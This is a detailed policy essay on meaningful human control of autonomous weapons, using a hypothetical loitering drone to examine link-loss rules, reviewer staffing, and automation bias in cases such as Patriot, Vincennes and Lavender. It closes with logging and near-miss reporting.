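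Congress may put the American phrase into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed defence bill text that would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The text also calls for systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A statute would make it harder for a defence secretary to drop the phrase, but the Pentagon would still largely decide what "appropriate" means unless Congress defined it.

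Boulanin and colleagues conclude that, under the existing law of war, users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires and trace them back to the people responsible. These requirements don't establish a general rule for how closely a human must be involved. If the law regulates only effects, a military may use any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results. If it also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves, even a very accurate machine can't replace them. States disagree about whether the law requires this, and better software won't resolve the disagreement.

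Militaries sometimes want tighter control for their own reasons. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile always searched for its own targets, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let aircrew choose the target with a laser.

### Strict control as the default

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to keep the flexibility without leaving everything to the user. They think human control has to do three jobs: prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

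1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a human watches and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks within the mission's goals, with no further human involvement.

By default, only levels 1 and 2 are acceptable. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules based on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people identified and mapped during planning, or in a simple environment where a human confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 could be enough to defend an occupied base or vehicle. Level 5 is never compatible with meaningful human control. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning from data and swarming,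 are reasons for stricter control.

Lantern is a loitering weapon whose software was trained on data, so it would probably have to stay at level 1 or 2. Its jamming mode, in which it attacks launchers by itself, is level 5 and therefore forbidden. The autonomous mode of the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, is also forbidden, though it has existed since the early 1990s.

Making strict control the default is a good idea because anyone who wants to remove the human has to justify it. Requiring states to agree on the exceptions is a weaker idea, since they can't yet agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A military could adopt the same default as an internal order without waiting for that agreement, and have a senior officer sign each exception. This would be less trustworthy than an international list because the military would be granting exceptions to itself, but investigators could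 see who approved each exception and why.

The levels also don't measure how well a human takes part. A reviewer who approves targets every few seconds is at level 3, while a commander who sends a weapon into a carefully checked stretch of empty sea is at level 5 but may well have made the better decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly deal with this by demanding training and displays that explain the software's suggestions, but a training requirement doesn't guarantee that reviewers have enough time.

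In 2021, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, said France should renounce *fully autonomous* lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any assessment of the situation by the command. The committee accepted *partially autonomous* lethal weapons, subject to safeguards. These may identify and attack targets, but only after commanders have assessed the situation and set limits of time, place and conditions.

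Lantern's jamming mode would probably count as partially autonomous in France if a commander had assessed the area and the drone couldn't rewrite its own limits. The same flight is autonomous under the American definition, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it. A government's promise to renounce "fully autonomous weapons" can therefore mean very little until that government defines the term. France's category of fully autonomous weapons is so narrow that it excludes most of the drones that worry people today.

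### When the link fails

The hardest case is when the link to the drone fails, which Lantern's designers built the jamming mode to handle. The drone can abort, wait or continue, and people have to choose which before launch.

*Aborting* means returning to base, switching off the warhead or crashing somewhere harmless. It is the safest choice for civilians, but it lets an enemy use a jammer to protect every launcher in the area. Returning may also be difficult if the jammer affects satellite navigation.

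*Waiting* means circling until the link comes back. For a drone that can stay up for an hour, this often has little downside, though the enemy may shoot the drone down or the launcher may leave. Waiting only postpones the choice, because the drone has to do something else when its battery runs out.

If Lantern continues after losing its data link, it could either finish an attack on a launcher that a person has already approved or look for a new one by itself. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after the data link failed. Finishing an approved attack is much easier to justify than starting a new search, but the approval still becomes outdated as the target moves. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres in 10 seconds and a kilometre in two minutes. After two minutes, the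 drone may still be tracking the right vehicle, but the person who approved the attack never saw the street it is now on. An approval should therefore expire, perhaps after 20 or 30 seconds.

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 version omits this requirement. The change matters less than it may seem, because Lantern's jamming mode needs senior approval anyway. Still, the old clause gave engineers a plain rule about lost communications, and Bell complains that the current policy offers only broad parameters.

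The best argument for letting a jammed drone find new targets is that jamming is most likely where the military most needs the drone. If the drone always aborts, the launchers keep firing, perhaps at a city. A commander might also use artillery instead and do more damage to the area. Even Bell acknowledges that full autonomy may be most desirable when communications fail.

The benefit of having drones abort when they lose their link depends on where they are operating. In the earlier example, the drones nominated 19 launchers and, by mistake, 5 other vehicles. Suppose half of the drones lose their link before anyone checks their nominations, and reviewers catch every mistake in the rest. If the cut-off drones abort, the force destroys 9 or 10 launchers and nothing else. If they continue, it destroys all 19, along with 2 or 3 of the wrong vehicles. In the tighter area, continuing would destroy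 8 or 9 more launchers and, on average, about 0.5 wrong vehicles. A commander could reasonably let cut-off drones continue in the tighter area but not in the original one.

These figures optimistically assume that the drone stays as accurate after losing its link. The Department of Defense lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and an enemy may use them together. The drone's positioning system could then fail at the same time as its link, and the drone could cross a boundary while nobody can see it.

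If a weapon switches to autonomous mode automatically when it loses its link, the enemy can also choose when that happens. An enemy who knows about the switch could place decoys beside a school, turn on a jammer and film the resulting strike. Crews also have an incentive to tolerate a slightly unreliable link, since losing it would free them from waiting for a reviewer.

If the link is lost, a sensible sequence would give Lantern up to 30 seconds to finish an attack on an approved target, then make it wait for a set period, then send it to a safe place. It could search for new targets only if a commander had unlocked that mode before takeoff, after assessing the whole area as if the drone would have no link from the start. Losing the link would therefore never give the drone more authority than a person had already granted it.

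### Missile defence and attacks on people

Some defensive weapons have to fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A missile that appears 6 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, the person would have 2 seconds per missile, and a slow answer could kill everyone on board. It makes sense for these weapons to fire unless the operator vetoes the shot, but nobody should count on that veto to catch most mistakes. The important human decisions come earlier, when an officer decides to switch on the automatic mode, sets the sector it covers and checks that no friendly or civilian aircraft should be there.

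The competing schemes largely agree about defences against rockets and missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision at level 4 for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and the American directive exempts supervised defences like it from senior review. These systems target weapons rather than people who might surrender, and destroying the wrong missile rarely harms a civilian. Falling debris still can, however, and shooting down an aircraft mistaken for a missile would be a disaster.

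Nearly all of these reasons support the opposite conclusion when the targets are people, who may be surrendering, wounded or not soldiers at all. If the drone waits for approval, the attacker usually loses only an opportunity. The drone should therefore not attack if the operator doesn't respond, and a person should check the target again just before the strike. Sometimes people will die because of the wait, as when enemy soldiers are about to overrun a position. But the defenders are then close enough to see whom they are fighting, so they can often pick the targets themselves.

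Amoroso and Tamburrini's appeal to moral agency would require a human decision even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Its force depends on whether it matters, to the person killed or to anyone else, that a human made the choice, and many people feel that it does. But if the point is to treat the target as a person, a reviewer who glances at a blurred figure and clicks also does little to achieve that. The argument therefore supports giving the reviewer enough time at least as strongly as it supports having a reviewer.

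### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose Lantern's 24 nominations in the original area all arrive within 8 minutes. A single reviewer would have 20 seconds for each. A proper check might take 60 seconds, since the reviewer has to study the image, compare it with data from another sensor and look for people nearby. At that rate the 24 checks would take 24 minutes of work, so three reviewers would have to work without a pause to finish in 8.

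A single reviewer who spends the full minute on each check will review 8 nominations and leave 16 unchecked. The default determines what happens to those 16. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that a full check catches every mistake.

| Reviewers | If nobody answers | Launchers attacked | Other vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack | 19 | 5 |
| One | Attack | 19 | About 3 |
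| One | Don't attack | About 6 | 0 |
| Three | Either | 19 | 0 |

A single reviewer with a veto stops only one or two of the five wrong attacks. If the same person has to approve each attack, there are no wrong attacks, but about 13 launchers escape. A commander unhappy with that result may tell the reviewer to spend 20 seconds on each nomination. The reviewer would then decide on all 24, but some of the decisions would be worse, particularly as people tend to accept what a machine proposes.

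Three reviewers are enough only if the nominations arrive evenly. If 12 come at once, the last ones wait 3 minutes before anyone looks at them, and by then a moving launcher may be 1.5 kilometres away. An image that takes two minutes to review delays everything behind it. A fourth reviewer would cut the workload to 75% of the available time, which leaves some room for bursts and slow images. Searching the tighter area would do the same for three reviewers, because it produces only 18 nominations.

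In some missions, fewer reviewers are needed if the drone can wait for their decisions. Lantern can circle for an hour, so one reviewer could check all 24 nominations in 24 minutes if the launchers stayed where they were. But launchers tend to drive away after firing, and a drone that circles for longer is easier to shoot down.

The number of reviewers needed is the number of nominations per minute multiplied by the minutes each check takes. Here, three nominations per minute at one minute each require three reviewers. If 24 drones each made one of the nominations, each reviewer could handle eight drones. A swarm of 240 would need 30 reviewers, or 60 if two people had to agree on each target, plus others to relieve them. The reviewers would all need working video links, which would be hard to maintain for 240 drones under jamming.

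This is a problem for companies that sell swarms, because much of the appeal is that swarms need so few people. According to Just Security, Anduril describes teams of cheap drones "under the command of a single human operator". One person can tell 240 drones where to go. But if that person also had to approve 240 targets in 8 minutes, they would have 2 seconds for each, and would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for every wrong attack despite having little real control.

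A commander who can't find 30 reviewers could approve a whole formation of tanks at once, as long as the formation stays together and the swarm attacks nothing else. Otherwise, the software could limit the swarm to as many nominations as the reviewers can check, and hold or discard the rest. Three reviewers could check three a minute, so 240 nominations would take 80 minutes, longer than Lantern can stay in the air. If that is too slow, the commander should treat the flight as an autonomous attack from the start, with the approval, small search area and cap on attacks that this requires.

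## How well do humans catch a machine's targeting errors?

The calculation that three reviewers could handle Lantern's 24 nominations assumed that a full check catches every mistake, but real crews miss some. In 2003, American soldiers operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after its software misidentified them as enemy missiles. Psychologists call this kind of failure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People can also make mistakes when the machine is right, as in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their radar was tracking accurately.

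### A false symbol over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen.

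The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot could have checked for a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

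The crew had little else to go on because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. According to the British board, they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's own study of the shootdowns, but the British figure is probably better because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

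"Automation bias" may be a slightly unfair name for what this crew did. A human could have stopped the engagement, but the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) separates human error from cases in which standard procedures tell operators to follow the software without thinking critically. The Patriot crew's situation was close to the second. US Central Command found that they had followed their rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

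### The second look that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but switched the launchers to standby so that it could not fire.

In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed its pilot. Under the improvised safeguard, an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under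 pressure.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that Central Command concluded operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If all three groups relied on the same kind of radar track, and interference had corrupted it, the agreement of the second and third groups added very little evidence that the identification was correct.

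The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to another problem, the rarity of real targets. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. They shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but because real targets were so rare, 2 of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Lantern's nominations went wrong for the same reason. The largely automatic protocol made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the board judged it a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

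The Army should have expected this. Patriot tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley, operators' training never covered the problem, so crews had little basis for judging when to doubt the machine. Hawley had also warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

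Afterwards, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept, because getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. In December 2004 the U.S. Army reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. It also added more oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like the two shootdowns into training and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

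These changes helped less than hoped. When the Army later tested new Patriot software, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017, Hawley reported that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not go as planned. The Army had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

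### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, but the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

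The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the mistake through several people. One operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. This convinced a second operator, who kept reporting that the airliner was descending and eventually started shouting, while the operator's own display showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer could have checked by glancing at his console, but he passed the report to the captain and later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

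Medical officers who advised the investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort data that doesn't fit. The crew had little time to recover from it, as seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for only about the last four minutes, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. The investigators thought he might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

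The usual summary, that people misread a machine that was right, is mostly fair, but *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, attributes more of the confusion to the computer. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about the old number, he got an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so he could not spot the contradiction there.

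Another American captain, Commander David Carlson of USS Sides, correctly concluded that the contact was an airliner. It was climbing steadily, gave off no fighter's radar emissions and didn't react when Sides pointed its missile radar at it. But Carlson didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that a ship with a much better radar must know more. His deference to another ship's equipment was also a kind of automation bias, and because of it the Vincennes lost its best chance of a correction.

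Telling crews to trust their machines less would have helped over Kuwait but would not have helped with Flight 655. In both cases, somebody needed to check the underlying evidence, such as the altitude reading or the missing identification codes, instead of relying on a label assigned by another person or a machine.

The US Navy had another accident of this kind in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation found that the system that would have identified the jets as friendly wasn't working, and the people on watch didn't know that. It also found that crew members skipped steps that would have prevented the launch, and either ignored or didn't hear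 calls to cease fire. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

### What the experiments add

Accidents can show how human review fails but not how often, because nobody investigates the errors that crews catch. Experiments can compare caught and missed errors, though the participants are usually civilians with nothing at stake.

The largest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI adviser. They described the adviser as either highly competent or less so. They examined how far people relied on the advice, including whether it made them change their answers.

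People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

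Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the military here because fairly junior personnel would do this sort of identification. Even if they would, it is less clear that they would respond to the machine as the public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* draws on earlier research to suggest that military officers may be particularly prone to automation bias. This is plausible, because soldiers learn to act quickly on information from systems they didn't build, as the Patriot crews did. But an officer who has watched a system fail has a reason for caution that a survey respondent lacks.

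An experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), came closer to a targeting decision. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in ambiguous images and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They gave a great deal of weight to a robot that had done nothing to earn their trust, though it isn't irrational to take a second opinion seriously when unsure.

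People may be worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that a reviewer who has approved 500 correct nominations in a row comes to see checking as wasted effort.

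A more accurate classifier can still reduce the share of errors that get through, even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose 21% of a weapon's target nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, so about 8% of all nominations are errors that get through. If a better classifier cuts the wrong share to 6% but the reviewers relax and catch only 20%, about 5% get through. The military is better off, but the share getting through falls by much less than the classifier's error rate, and most of the protection now comes from the software.

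### Lavender

The best-known allegation of careless review concerns Lavender, an AI system that does not itself fire weapons. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli military had used Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army had approved wide use of its lists after manually checking a sample and finding Lavender about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

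The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. According to the military, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The military and the officers disagree about what Lavender was. They disagree less than they seem to about how people reviewed its output, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they say happened. Both accounts could be true if analysts ignored the directives. Testimony from six people with direct experience is substantial evidence, but outsiders can't tell how typical the 20-second checks were, and the military has not published data that would settle it.

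If the officers' account is right, what reviewers checked was a bigger problem than how long they spent checking it. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would not have been militants. Confirming that a target is male catches the error if the software has picked a woman, but not if it has picked a man who shares a militant's name or inherited a militant's old phone, even if the reviewer spends an hour on the check.

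Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because people chose whether and when to attack. The case therefore doesn't show how well a drone selects targets by itself, but it is directly relevant to the most popular remedy for autonomous weapons, which is to have a human approve each target. According to the officers, a human did approve each target but contributed almost nothing. If the rule for Lantern requires approval without specifying what the reviewer must check, its reviewers could contribute just as little.

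### Do people judge better under fire?

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgment but opens with a case in which it failed. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, and snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos gave permission to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

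Ramos writes that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but does not conclude that a machine should have decided, because close combat depends on inferring what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software compares the image with patterns it has learned, whereas a soldier can consider the context and the child's behaviour. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, but denies that more data and computing power would make them work as well on a city street.

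But Ramos had human judgment, good information and elite soldiers, and still got it wrong. There are many similar cases. During the 2003 invasion, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board. In March 2026, on the third day of the US war against Iran, at least one Kuwaiti fighter is believed to have shot down American F-15Es, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. All six aviators survived. It is not clear what part, if any, automated systems played in the Kuwaiti incident.

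Ramos gives reasons to doubt that a machine could make fewer mistakes than soldiers on the same street, but "structurally cannot" is a strong claim about a technology that is improving quickly. A military could test the claim for a particular weapon by giving soldiers and software the same scenes and the same few seconds to judge them. If the machine made fewer mistakes, Ramos would have to rely on the moral argument for having a human decide.

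The comparison also leaves out the arrangement most militaries propose, in which a machine nominates targets and a person reviews them. The person adds most when they know something the machine doesn't. A platoon leader who has watched a street all morning may recognise the man with the broom. A reviewer a hundred kilometres away, looking at one frame from the same camera the software used, can add much less, however good human judgment is in general.

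### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training is the most common remedy, and its record is mixed. The Patriot experience suggests that crews can learn to handle errors they have practised but still fail at new ones. The Defense Science Board wanted simulations with "unbriefed surprises" for this reason. Hawley recommends difficult cases and long hands-on experience over drills, but accepts that even with this training, people are poor at watching a machine for hours and stepping in at the right moment.

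A short course on AI could make a sceptical soldier overconfident, if Horowitz and Kahn's curve also describes how one person changes while learning. Their survey compared different people and didn't train anybody, so it can't show whether this happens. It would still be sensible to spend most of a course on the particular weapon's known failures, which the Patriot crews never heard about.

*Displaying uncertainty* has some support. People in the same experiment responded to how competent their adviser was supposed to be, which suggests that honest information about reliability can change behaviour. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so better training can't fully compensate for a badly designed interface.

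Lantern's display should show the expected share of wrong nominations in the area being searched, not the classifier's 95% detection rate. It should also show which inputs are missing or broken. A message such as "No reply to challenge; second code not loaded" might have made the Patriot crew hesitate, and a plain warning that the identification system was down would have been useful on the Gettysburg.

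*Independent second review* works well in theory. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong nominations and mistakenly rejects 10% of correct ones. These rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on reviewers judging independently. If an attack needs every reviewer's approval, the 24 nominations in Lantern's original area turn out as follows.

| Review | Wrong vehicles attacked | Launchers attacked |
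|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 19 |
| One reviewer | 2 | About 17 |
| Two who judge separately | About 1 | About 15 |
| Two, but the second copies the first | 2 | About 17 |

The real cases resemble the last row. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes was supposed to evaluate reports but just repeated one. In 2003, two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake about the F/A-18. A second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before learning what the first one decided, and preferably use a different sensor. The reviewer also needs an easy way to object, since Carlson's correct answer could not help the Vincennes while he kept it to himself. These measures require more people, and staffing was already difficult with one reviewer per target.

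Minimum review times help if something useful can happen during the wait. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would have given the computer new information. The captain of the Vincennes held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and an officer wanted to shoot, but the reports he received while he waited became less accurate. Minimum times are also impossible for most missile defence. Waiting does little harm when the target is a person or a building that will still be there in ten minutes. The military should probably set a minimum time for those targets, along with a list of what the reviewer must check, so that reviewers can't satisfy the rule just by letting the time pass.

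*Planted test cases* may be the most promising remedy, though there is little direct evidence from weapons. A military would slip known errors, such as a farm trailer labelled as a launcher, into the stream of nominations and see whether the reviewer rejects them. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The tests should make reviewers more alert, since people have been found to check less when a machine is always right. The software must prevent any real attack on a planted target, and the reviewer must not be able to tell which cases are fake.

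Planted cases also measure how well reviewers catch errors, which none of the other remedies does by itself. The sample has to be large enough to give a reliable estimate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If a whole unit catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. The officials who approve Lantern could then use that figure instead of assuming that a human check catches everything, and refuse to let a unit rely on human review if its score is too low.

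## What is recorded, and what follows when a strike goes wrong?

A unit can work out its reviewers' catch rate only if it records what each of them saw and decided. Investigators need that record and much more after a strike goes wrong, because they can't question a drone as they would a soldier.

### What a log must hold

Suppose Lantern has destroyed a farm trailer and killed the driver. The commander says the drone stayed inside the approved area, the developer says the software passed its tests, and the reviewer remembers approving something that looked like a rocket launcher. All three may be telling the truth, so an investigator would need most of the records in this table to find out what went wrong.

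| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Software version and its test results | Whether the drone flew with the software that officials approved |
| Settings at launch, including the date of the no-strike map | Whether the crew followed the orders, and whether the orders were too loose |
| Orders, with names and times | Who approved the area and unlocked the autonomous mode |
| Sensor data from before the attack | Whether the driver was visible |
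| Confidence scores, including those of rejected objects | Whether the trailer only just passed as a launcher |
| Human inputs, with times and a copy of the screen | Whether the reviewer had 40 seconds or 4, and what there was to see |
| Condition of the radio link, navigation and sensors | Whether jamming or a fault contributed |

The scores help investigators work out who should answer for the strike. If the threshold was 0.90 and the trailer scored 0.91, a slightly higher threshold would have saved the driver, so the investigator should talk to whoever chose the threshold. If the trailer scored 0.99, hardly any threshold would have helped, and the fault lies with the training or testing. The investigator can't distinguish these cases if the log entry reads only "target confirmed".

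The clocks that timestamp the records all have to be synchronized. If the drone's clock runs 15 seconds slow, an abort order that an operator sent 10 seconds before impact will appear to have come 5 seconds after it, and investigators may blame the operator for a radio failure.

Good records can also correct honest witnesses. On the Vincennes, stored radar data let investigators correct the crew's memory of a diving aircraft.

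In one respect software is easier to investigate than a person, whose decision can't be rerun. If the military has kept the exact version that flew and the images it received, engineers can run it again and should get nearly the same scores. They can then edit the tarpaulin out of the picture and see whether the software still classifies the trailer as a launcher.

### Who keeps the log

Neither the unit that launched the drone nor the manufacturer should hold the only copy of the drone's log, since both have an interest in what investigators find. A records office outside the unit's chain of command could receive a copy automatically. The unit could still read the log to prepare the next mission, and the manufacturer could get the technical data from it to fix faults.

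Cryptography can make tampering easy to detect. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters one entry must also recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. If the unit sends its newest hash to the records office every few minutes, even this can be detected, because the altered log will no longer match the hashes on file. Each hash is only about 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the mission.

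Hashing protects only what went into the log. It can't be used to detect that an operator entered a false reason or that the camera was misaligned. It also can't restore a deleted entry, so the office needs the records as well as the hashes.

The military should keep everything it records for some years by default, and freeze the relevant files as soon as anyone alleges harm to a civilian. Allegations can arrive months after a strike, once relatives or aid workers have reached the place. Storage is cheap enough that cost is a poor reason to delete anything soon. An hour of video at 2 megabits per second takes up 0.9 gigabytes, so a swarm of 240 drones would produce about 216 gigabytes an hour, which fits on one ordinary drive.

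### When the drone is destroyed or jammed

Lantern destroys itself when it attacks, so only drones that did not attack return with full recordings. The drone must transmit the useful parts of the record before impact, or they must be recorded elsewhere from the start.

A military can keep many of the records in the table on the ground. The software version, settings, orders and map all exist before takeoff, so jamming the drone cannot erase them. Even if the drone has no radio, these records would be enough to show who chose the area and what the drone was permitted to attack.

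In flight, the drone should send its smallest records first. Suppose jamming has cut the link to 10 kilobits per second. A 200-byte text entry with the time, position and score takes about 0.16 seconds to send. A 5-kilobyte thumbnail takes 4 seconds and a 50-kilobyte image takes 40. Lantern's dive lasts 20 seconds, so if it starts sending as the dive begins, the text and thumbnail will arrive but the full image won't.

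If no data gets through, Lantern could send a copy over a short-range link for another drone in the group to store, or drop a small recorder before it dives. A second drone could film the site afterwards, as Ukraine reportedly did near Chasiv Yar. Such footage would show the damage but not what the software detected.

Recorders create a security problem, because the enemy may find them. Ukrainian experts could study the drones that flew at Zaporizhzhia only because their computers were unencrypted. A drone can encrypt its log with a public key, so that only the holder of a separate private key can read it. That would keep the log from the enemy, but also from investigators on the side that was attacked, who often reach the wreckage first.

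As a last resort, engineers could fly the same software over the same fields without a warhead and count how often it targets a trailer. This would measure the risk the commander took, though it couldn't establish what happened on the day of the strike. A military could reasonably ban drones that leave no record of their attacks from areas where civilians are likely to be.

### Near misses and complaints

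In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Its crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

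A similar system would suit autonomous weapons well. When a reviewer stops Lantern from attacking a bus, nobody gets hurt or opens an inquiry, but another unit may be about to use the same software where there are similar buses. If reviewers catch 60% of Lantern's wrong nominations, there are three near misses for every two bad attacks, and if they catch 90%, there are nine for every one. As reviewers get better, a larger share of the evidence about the software's faults comes from near misses.

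Rejected target nominations can be reported automatically from the log. Reports from people are more useful for what the log doesn't contain, such as a crew noticing just before launch that it had loaded yesterday's map. People will report such mistakes more readily if doing so doesn't hurt their chances of promotion. Units also have to share the reports more widely, perhaps through something like the incident repository that members of Congress have proposed.

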